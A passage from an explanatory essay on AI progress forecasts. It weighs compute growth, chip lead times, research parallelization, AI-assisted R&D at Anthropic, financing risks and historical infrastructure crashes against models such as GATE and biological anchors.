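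The dates are already outdated. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, reports that task length is growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in the old trend. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. They attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

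This is also a problem for the theory, because progress changed pace without a matching change in the growth of computing. Reasoning models came from a new training method, and money alone does not explain why researchers found it when they did. The theory may still be right about progress between such discoveries. It is also plausible that slower growth in computing would delay the next discovery, because researchers would have fewer chances to test ideas.

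### Lead times

Some purchases take years to arrive. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment.

| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | 6 months |
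| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Investors could pay for several increases at once, but they would lose enormous sums if they misjudged demand. According to the analysis, they will probably build in stages instead, checking the returns from each stage before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow the whole process. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have had about $1 trillion worth of computing around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved the date to around 2035.

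Determined companies can sometimes build data centres much faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first large one, Colossus, in 122 days, when a year or two was normal. Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, whereas the lead-time analysis had started from 2.2-fold for OpenAI. But developers are now renting data centres that other companies began building years ago, and a gigawatt data centre still takes about two years to build. Money investors commit in December 2026 will therefore do little to increase the largest training runs of 2027, unless it buys capacity from somebody else.

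### Experiments that have to wait for each other

More money also can't buy the result of an experiment before the experiment finishes. Suppose a team needs ten rounds of experiments to perfect a new training method. If each round takes two weeks and the team needs its results to design the next, the project takes 20 weeks. With ten times as many chips, the team can test ten times as many variations in each round, so it may need fewer rounds. But if it still needs all ten, the project still takes 20 weeks.

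In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that forecasters have neglected this limit. He points out that a factory with twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice, whereas two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of discoveries. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

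Trammell thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any given moment, whereas growth models usually assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Better tools can raise this limit. For example, a good simulator lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. Faster chips also shorten each experiment. But developing these tools is itself research and takes time.

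The ceiling probably mattered little in the past, because researchers were scarce, but it could matter much more if companies can run millions of AI researchers. Trammell describes three possibilities. If coordination tools improve as fast as the supply of research effort, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If the tools improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly than the technology, AI may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which is closest to the truth.

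### Is AI research replacing money?

If AI can do more of the research, developers may make faster progress without spending more. The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation based on confidential company data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the evaluators spent 11 weeks examining test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

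Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes researchers who concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI's help with research. They saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but said their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

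Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the size of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models. AI was already strongest on well-specified tasks, so the models may not have improved as quickly at ordinary office work.

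Research has accelerated, but AI is not doing it alone. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development, up from almost nothing in January (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*).

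METR's finding about training compute also leaves open a different role for money. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *E* is the computing available for research. If AI doubles the labour and computing stays the same, progress becomes 46 per cent faster. If both double, it becomes twice as fast. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing, because otherwise they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli estimates that once we count this extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to less than half.

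### Getting more from each experiment

AI could reduce the need for money more directly by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the same problems with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

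The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours on the chip and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

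A company that needs fewer experiments can finish sooner on the same chips. This is especially useful for experiments that must run in sequence, where buying more chips helps least. Opus 5.5 also cost less, averaging $282 an attempt compared with $9,123 for the experts, including the coding agent and the chip.

Models were reaching good solutions much faster, but their final results improved much less. Measured by the best score they reached within the 40 hours, their performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

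The problems were also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could have been chance. They also found no new inventions among 540 of the models' submissions, most of which combined or adjusted known methods. But the human experts' submissions contained none either, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little to expect one.

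Models look weaker when they have to decide what is worth studying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that researchers actually pursued, and found that the models reached only about 18 per cent of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas. The more unusual AI proposals did not seem to be better than what people were doing. Experts who reviewed a selection without knowing who had written each proposal gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared.

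### What if the number of chips stopped growing?

The value of AI researchers without new chips depends on how well labour can substitute for computing. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that only computing limits the search for better algorithms, so extra labour does nothing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula that allows some substitution. With equal weights on labour and computing, and both set to 1 today, the rate of progress is

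(½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means each input becomes less useful when the other is scarce. With ρ = −0.2 and fixed computing, the *L* term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the rate approaches (½)^(−5), or about 30 times today's. The table compares the models when the number of chips is fixed.

| Model | Speed-up if AI makes research labour 10 times as productive | Speed-up with unlimited AI labour |
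|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | None | None |
| Forethought, with ρ = −0.2 | 2.8-fold | About 30-fold |
| Tadepalli | 3.5-fold | No limit |

Anthropic's experience is evidence against the top row, unless growth in the computing used for experiments explains the whole acceleration. It isn't yet enough to choose between the other two rows, because their answers are similar until labour becomes extremely abundant. Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once would lower the answers in both of those rows.

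In the lower two models, AI researchers reduce the harm from a shortage of money, but they also make an extra dollar of computing more productive, since there is more labour to use it. AI agents also need chips. Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between its agents, their experiments and its customers.

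## What if investment stalls in the next few years?

Some forecasters think AGI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. They argue that spending, chip supply and the number of researchers cannot keep growing this fast. If developers have not built AGI by the time this growth ends, their progress will become much slower. The growth could end sooner if investors get nervous.

### The argument for 2030 or much later

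Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument in an addendum to his *Situational Awareness* essay. He had thought it arbitrary to single out one decade until he asked how much effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If nobody knows whether AGI needs a thousand or a billion times more effective compute, AGI is most likely to arrive while effective compute is growing fastest. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow about 100,000-fold in four years. Ordinary computer chips improved only 10- to 30-fold per decade, even in their best decades.

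He thought three causes of this speed could each happen only once:

- **Spending.** A developer can go from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 billion, but after that its budget can't grow much faster than the economy.
- **Specialised hardware.** Chip designers gained a great deal by moving from general processors to AI chips that do less precise arithmetic. Once the chips are fully specialised, this gain ends.
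- **Talent.** Scientists and engineers are moving into AI from other fields, and eventually most of those who could contribute will already be there.

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar conclusion from the limits on particular resources. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so their share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. From 2029, ASML might be able to support growth of only 20 per cent a year in world chip production. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, the computing available for AI would then grow by about 50 per cent a year, whereas it now triples each year.

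| Period | Aschenbrenner (2024) | 80,000 Hours (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | AI can do all remote jobs by 2027 | All the main causes of progress continue |
| 2028–2030 | Computing clusters cost $100 billion to $1 trillion each, and the gains from specialised chips run out | Growth in computing probably begins to slow |
| 2031–2032 | Progress becomes several times slower | Growth in the research workforce slows too, unless AI can replace researchers |

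Spending figures for 2026 support the first of Aschenbrenner's three points. The nine largest cloud companies are investing $957 billion this year. If their investment were limited to 5 per cent of world output, or about $5.5 trillion, and grew by 60 per cent a year, it would reach that limit in less than four years.

We can roughly calculate how such a slowdown would change the date. Training compute is now growing about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 17.5-fold. If training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year after 2030, and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would roughly double each year. The table counts from the start of 2027.

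| Increase in effective compute that AGI needs | Arrival if growth continues | Arrival if growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2029 | 2029 |
| 100,000-fold | 2031 | 2031 |
| 1 million-fold | 2031 | 2034 |
| 100 million-fold | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10 billion-fold | 2035 | 2047 |

If every tenfold step is equally likely to be the last one needed, the chance of AGI in any given year falls by about three-quarters after 2030. This supports the claim that the next few years are unusually important. It gives less support to the idea of a long wait, since most of the delayed dates still fall within the "decades" horizon. The calculation also assumes that progress depends on quantity, so it would predict the date poorly if AGI needs a new idea.

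80,000 Hours gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30 per cent chance that this happens later but before 2036, and a 30 per cent chance of any other outcome. It adds that these estimates can easily shift by 25 percentage points from day to day.

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the argument. In 2024 he founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which has invested in chip makers, power companies and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* People who believe that AGI will come either this decade or not for a long time have good reason to buy such shares now. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports that the fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and lost 65 per cent in the third quarter. Because the fund had invested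 borrowed money, it had to sell most of its listed shares when prices fell, whatever Aschenbrenner thought of their long-term prospects. Companies that borrow to build data centres run a similar risk.

### How a stall would happen

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that computing and investment can probably keep growing at their recent rates until 2030. It identifies three kinds of event as most likely to change this. Society could turn against the build-out, with investors losing confidence or regulators imposing strict rules. Chips or electricity could run short. The way people develop AI could also change, for example if AI automates much of the research, which would probably speed progress up.

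A stall that began with investors would start with disappointing revenue, which could still be growing, but more slowly than lenders had assumed. Competition can slow revenue growth even while use is rising, because it pushes developers to cut prices. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes discounts of up to 75 per cent. Debt makes slow growth more dangerous because lenders, unlike shareholders, expect payment on fixed dates. JPMorgan Chase expects about $5.5 trillion of capital spending on AI between now and 2030, three-quarters of it paid for with debt, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous*.

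Lenders would withdraw next, and some already have. New AI debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lenders have been hardest on CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing. It commits to buildings for 15 years or more but rents space in them to customers for shorter periods, as The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* explains. The yield on its bonds rose from 10 per cent in July to almost 18 per cent in late November, according to the earlier Hindustan Times article and Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, while Meta and Alphabet have had to pay only modestly more to borrow.

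Governments can also deter lenders. In November the United States began requiring licences for companies in Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries to buy advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that banks then paused billions of dollars of loans for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Loans to buy chips have suffered most, because lenders fear that the chips will become obsolete before borrowers repay. Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares Management, said he does not know how to judge how quickly the chips lose value, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). This matters because a shorter working life can raise annual repayments more than a much higher interest rate. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it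 in equal instalments over five years owes $2.3 billion a year at 5 per cent interest. At 11 per cent, about what one AI cloud company recently paid, it owes $2.7 billion. If the chips can earn money for only three years and the company must repay the loan in that time, it owes $4.1 billion a year at 11 per cent.

Companies that cannot borrow would then cut their orders. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in its latest quarter. About 44 per cent went to smaller cloud companies and AI developers that often need Nvidia's help to get credit (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). Nvidia has become more careful about this help. *AI央行CEO回任* (洪) reports that its guarantees no longer apply if construction runs late.

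Chip orders had not fallen by late November. *Nvidia's Record Q3 Results Can't Silence Wall Street*, from NDTV Profit, reports record revenue and a forecast of further growth, although Nvidia's shares had lost nearly 40 per cent since October. But a stall would appear late in sales figures because customers order chips well in advance. Google has reportedly cut its 2027 plans for one of its own chips by about 20 per cent, which could be an early sign of a stall or just a change of design.

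Finally, AI companies would have less computing for research. Laboratories have to use some of their chips to serve customers, because they need sales to pay the cloud companies that rent them many of their chips and to satisfy investors. Some scenarios of very rapid progress assume instead that a leading laboratory can devote nearly all its chips to improving its own models. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for research and 40,000 to serve customers. If it can't get any more and its customers' use grows by half, serving them takes 60,000 chips and leaves 40,000 for research, a third fewer than before.

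If investment stalled instead because customers used less than a laboratory had expected, the laboratory would have spare chips, which it could give to its researchers for as long as it could afford the rent. Research would suffer most if credit became scarce while customers still wanted more.

### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is the most detailed study of whether lenders will limit AI progress. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, while its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, the study had identified nearly $50 billion of borrowing for the project, most of it by companies other than Anthropic.

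About $34.5 billion is for Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips and so profits from the deal, has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of that $30 billion. They wanted 8.5 per cent on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last.

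A further $15.2 billion is for five data centres. The developers borrow against future rent from Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack does not pay.

The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for leading AI companies. It shows convincingly that a developer can obtain far more computing than it could buy with its own money. But only 13 per cent of the chip loan depends on Anthropic without a guarantee from Broadcom. If Broadcom had to pay, it would probably be when demand for AI was weak and its own sales were falling, so suppliers cannot give such guarantees without limit. The study was also published on 12 August, before most of the lenders' retreat in the autumn.

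The arrangement does protect Anthropic if new lending suddenly stops, because lenders have already committed the money for the chips. They will release it in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so the chips should keep arriving for months.

### What survived the railway and telecoms crashes

The AI boom is already one of the two largest infrastructure booms in American history, along with the railways, according to Noahpinion's *AI vs. the railroads*. Parekh puts peak annual investment at 3.6 per cent of American GDP for AI, 2.2 per cent for railways and 1.1 per cent for the internet and telecoms. Noahpinion warns that such estimates vary widely, and some put the railways above 5 per cent. American railway companies borrowed more than they could repay, and their crash in 1873 led to a long depression.

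Britain had a railway boom in the 1840s. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and construction spending fell by roughly three-quarters between 1847 and the early 1850s. Companies abandoned many lines that Parliament had authorised, but they kept finished lines open and completed others already under way. The network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850, while passenger journeys roughly doubled.

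American telecoms companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Their investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003, and large companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Most of the long-distance fibre was still unused. Yet internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout the crash, and new owners who had bought networks cheaply could offer low prices. The spare fibre later carried online video. Annual investment took about two decades to come close to its 2000 level again.

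In both cases, use never fell. The crashes ruined investors but did not make travel or communication less useful. People could similarly use more AI every year after an AI crash. But developers need growing investment to train much larger models, and in telecoms, investment took a very long time to return to its old rate even though use kept growing.

### What would be left after an AI crash?

Data-centre buildings, power plants and grid connections can last for decades, and trained models and published research survive a bankruptcy. But chips wear out, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A cable from 1999 can carry far more data today than when it was new because engineers can replace the equipment at each end, whereas the owner of an old AI chip has to replace the chip itself.

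This makes a complete halt to spending more harmful than it was for railways, but a partial fall less harmful than we might expect. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so chips sold in the past year provide about 60 per cent of the computing now in use. The table shows the total computing in use, with today's level as 1, assuming that every chip lasts five years and price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year.

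| Spending on chips | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Falls by three-quarters, then stays flat | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Stops completely | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Even a fall as deep as that in British railway investment would leave the world with nearly twice as much AI computing after three years, though this is far below the present trend. In the bottom row, almost nothing changes at first, but all the chips are gone after five years. The example may be too optimistic about price-performance, since chip makers with fewer sales would have less money to develop better chips. But buyers might pay much less for each chip once the present shortages ended.

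The largest training runs could grow faster than total AI computing for a while. *AI in 2030* says that a single leading run uses only about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing, and other work by Epoch AI suggests that most AI computing does not go to leading developers. A run ten times as large, equivalent to about 17 months of growth at the current rate of 5-fold a year, would therefore need about a quarter of the existing chips. After a crash, bankrupt cloud companies might rent out their chips cheaply, but only a developer that still had money could rent them. Google, with its advertising revenue, would be in a better position than a laboratory that owed large payments on chips leased at boom prices.

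### Why a stall might not happen, or might not matter

People have predicted a stall before and been wrong. In 2024 many observers thought progress was slowing because larger models were bringing smaller gains, just as researchers were learning to train models to reason. Forecasts by people who expected rapid progress have also been too cautious. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but AI reached 97 per cent in September 2026.

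Worries about money have not been borne out so far either. Noahpinion recalls that in summer 2025 spending on data centres was growing much faster than AI revenue. Spending has accelerated since then, but coding agents have made revenue accelerate even more. This is good evidence that sceptics underestimated demand, but weaker evidence that lenders will be repaid, because people who warn about a boom are usually wrong for several years before they are right. Noahpinion concludes that a crash is not obviously near, but that slower revenue growth would now do more harm because companies have borrowed so much.

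80,000 Hours expects revenue to help pay for further growth. It estimates that leading AI developers' revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Starting from about $100 billion a year, revenue would reach $10 trillion in just over four years if it tripled annually, or in under three years at the 2026 rate.

But $10 trillion is almost a tenth of world output. Customers would pay that much only if AI could do a large part of all office work, so the projection assumes something close to AGI and can't be independent evidence that AGI will arrive in time to cover the costs. Forecasts differ widely even for the next year. Aschenbrenner's fund estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if growth meets more obstacles. Financial analysts expect the company's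 revenue for all of 2027 to be about $130 billion.

AI-assisted research is a better reason to think progress could survive a stall, because it might let developers do more with the chips they have. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI could speed up coding enough to start accelerating AI progress as a whole around 2028, and that several years of progress might then happen in less than a year.

The earlier calculation implies that if training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms slowed in proportion, AI would have to make algorithmic progress almost eight times as fast to restore today's growth in effective compute. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would restore about half of that growth. Two of the formulas in the previous section give roughly a threefold speedup if AI makes researchers ten times as productive but the number of chips stays fixed. AI-assisted research could therefore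 make a stall much less damaging, but it probably wouldn't fully offset the stall unless AI could do nearly all the work.

### What can incentives change within five years?

A large enough reward can remove some of the obstacles. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, and AI companies with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for a much faster expansion. But if TSMC saw strong demand and began building an advanced chip factory in 2027, the factory would not open until 2031 or 2032, too late to help much in reaching general AI by 2031. Money that arrives after 2028 can still buy existing chips from other users, hire researchers and keep data-centre projects from going bankrupt.

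The potential value of AGI cannot guarantee that investment will continue. Lenders to a data centre receive interest, not a share of the profits from AGI, so they care whether customers will pay the rent next year. They can all withdraw even if each thinks AGI would be worth trillions. Regulation or a war over Taiwan could also interrupt the supply of chips, however much buyers offered.

A reward cannot reduce the amount of computing that AGI needs. If AGI needs only 1,000 times today's effective compute, developers might reach it in 2029, partly with chips and data centres that companies have already ordered. If it needs a million times as much, they would not reach it until late 2031, even if compute kept growing at its present rate. A forecast of AGI within five years therefore depends mainly on how close developers already are, which we can learn very little about from the size of the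 reward.

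## Does demand carry development through over two or three decades?

Two or three decades is long enough for companies to build several generations of chip factories and for customers to replace investors as the main source of money. Development could then pay for itself, with each advance letting AI do more kinds of work and the revenue from that work funding the next advance.

How well this works depends on how strongly revenue responds to better AI. Suppose spending grows by a factor *s* each year, while better chips and algorithms multiply what a dollar achieves by a factor *x*. Effective compute then grows by *s* × *x*. If revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to the power *e*, sales keep up with spending only when

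(*s* × *x*)^*e* ≥ *s*

*x* is now about 5.2, because price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve about 3.5-fold. The table shows the fastest growth in spending that sales could then support.

| *e* | Revenue when effective compute is 10 times as large | Growth in spending that sales can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times as large | 1.2-fold a year |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 1.7-fold a year |
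| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 5.2-fold a year |

Revenue has recently responded strongly to growth in effective compute. If effective compute grew at its present rate throughout, 80,000 Hours' estimates of leading developers' revenue imply an *e* of roughly 0.4 in 2024 and 0.6 in 2026. An *e* of 0.43 is enough for revenue to keep up with training costs that grow 3.5-fold a year. These figures probably overstate the strength of the loop, since some customers in 2026 were catching up with abilities that models already had. The response must also weaken eventually, because customers will not pay more for work than it is worth to them.

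### GATE, a model of the loop

In 2025 Epoch AI published the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which anyone can run online with their own assumptions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the loop into three modules:

1. **Development.** Money buys chips and pays for research on hardware and algorithms, which together produce effective compute. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, but better hardware designs improve only new chips. About 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
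2. **Automation.** Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available for each.
3. **Macroeconomics.** Human and digital workers produce the world's output with the help of capital and land. People consume some of the output and invest the rest, partly in more AI.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest by comparing every possible path of spending and picking the one that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counted for less. According to the shorter announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the planner invests well before AI produces much of value because it foresees what full automation will be worth. Early investment therefore depends more on expectations than on revenue.

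*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. That is about 26 times what the nine large cloud companies are investing in 2026. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner could justify an enormous investment.

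The model has two main brakes on investment. One is the cost of expanding quickly. If the planner adds chips equal to a proportion *y* of the existing stock in a year, each chip costs

((1 + *ay*)^χ − 1) / (χ*ay*)

times its ordinary price. Here *a* and χ describe how hard it is for suppliers to expand, and the paper considers values of χ above 2. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, adding 50 per cent to the stock makes each chip 1.6 times as expensive, while adding 400 per cent makes it 10 times as expensive. Even a planner with all the world's money would therefore spread its purchases over several years.

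Doubt about whether AI will work also holds back investment. Potlogea and Ho tried a version in which the planner sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can never do more than 30 per cent of tasks. The planner cannot find out until AI reaches that level, so it invests less at first. They also made the planner undervalue research tenfold, to represent companies that cannot keep most of the benefits of their research. With both changes, initial investment fell to around 15 per cent of world output. Most of the fall came from uncertainty, because undervaluing research made hardly any difference by itself.

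But in every version of GATE, enough effective compute does lead to full automation, so the pessimists turn out to be wrong. The model can show how their doubt delays investment, but not what happens if they are right.

### What moves GATE's dates

According to *GATE*, the speed of automation depends mainly on the "FLOP gap" (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a unit of computing). The gap is the effective compute AI needs to do every task, divided by the amount at which it begins to automate more tasks than it does today. Between those two amounts, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. The table assumes that full automation needs a million times today's effective compute, and leaves out tasks that AI already does.

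| Effective compute (today = 1) | Tasks automated with a 100-fold gap | With a million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 million | 100% | 100% |

Demand is more likely to sustain development if the gap is wide, because AI then earns more at every step and sales can help pay for the next one. With a narrow gap, investors have to pay for a 10,000-fold increase before they see any extra return. The rapid growth of AI revenue since 2023 is good evidence against a very narrow gap, although a few hard tasks could still separate today's products from general AI.

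GATE's results also depend on how badly the remaining human tasks hold up everything else. A parameter ρ measures how well one task can substitute for another, and its default value is −0.65. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the others. Total labour input then becomes

(1 − *f*)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

times as large. If people cannot change tasks, the exponent is 1/ρ.

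| Share of tasks automated | Labour input if people can change tasks | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times as large | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Each further task is worth more to automate than the one before because, as in Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a process limits the whole. This is a strong reason to expect that demand would not disappear partway to general AI. As automated work became cheap, employers would pay more and more for the work that only people could do, and a developer who automated that work too could charge more for it.

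The same mechanism makes GATE's economy grow implausibly fast. In the default run, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Even if investors are uncertain, research is undervalued and workers cannot change tasks, growth in the model reaches 12 per cent a year once AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

Epoch AI says these outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. In the result most relevant to this horizon, the world economy can produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. This supports only the conclusion that, if effective compute is all that general AI needs, the world can afford it by about 2045.

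It is less clear whether the world will choose to buy it. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so far below what the planner in their model would choose, but they think their results are some evidence that it is too low. More likely, the gap exists because the model leaves out much of what worries investors. It assumes that AI can do physical work without robots and that the planner can wait decades for a return without going bankrupt.

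### Ceilings on spending

Many forecasters assume how much people will be willing to spend. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and then asked when somebody would be able and willing to buy that much. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy, then grow only as fast as GDP. On these assumptions, spending reaches that 1 per cent limit in the early 2040s. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, but in 2022 she moved it forward to about 2040.

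Cotra's starting point was about right. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and growth of 3.5-fold a year gives roughly $1 billion in 2025. But she assumed that spending would double every two years, which is only 1.4-fold a year and much too low. At 3.5-fold, the cost of a training run would reach her ceiling of 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $320 billion, around 2030. The cloud companies' total investment is already about 3 per cent of American GDP, but her ceiling applied to a single run, and no run has come close to it.

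Any ceiling of this kind slows the growth of training compute. At current rates, training compute increases tenfold every 1.4 years. Once spending can grow only as fast as GDP, at perhaps 3 per cent a year, the next tenfold increase takes 5.4 years. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 10 per cent of GDP would extend fast growth by less than two years and bring later milestones forward by about five years.

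Faster economic growth would let training compute grow faster, but not as fast as before. If AI made GDP grow by 20 per cent a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would still take about four years. For faster progress than that, AI would also have to speed up improvements in chips or algorithms.

### Erdil's case for decades

Forecasts based on revenue need not assume a ceiling. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asked when AI sales would be large enough to show that AI was doing all remote work, meaning work people can do from home. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year from such work. Erdil scaled this up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of remote jobs in most countries, and got about $20 trillion.

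Erdil used Nvidia's revenue as a measure of the AI industry because it comes from audited accounts and covers many kinds of buyer. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles.

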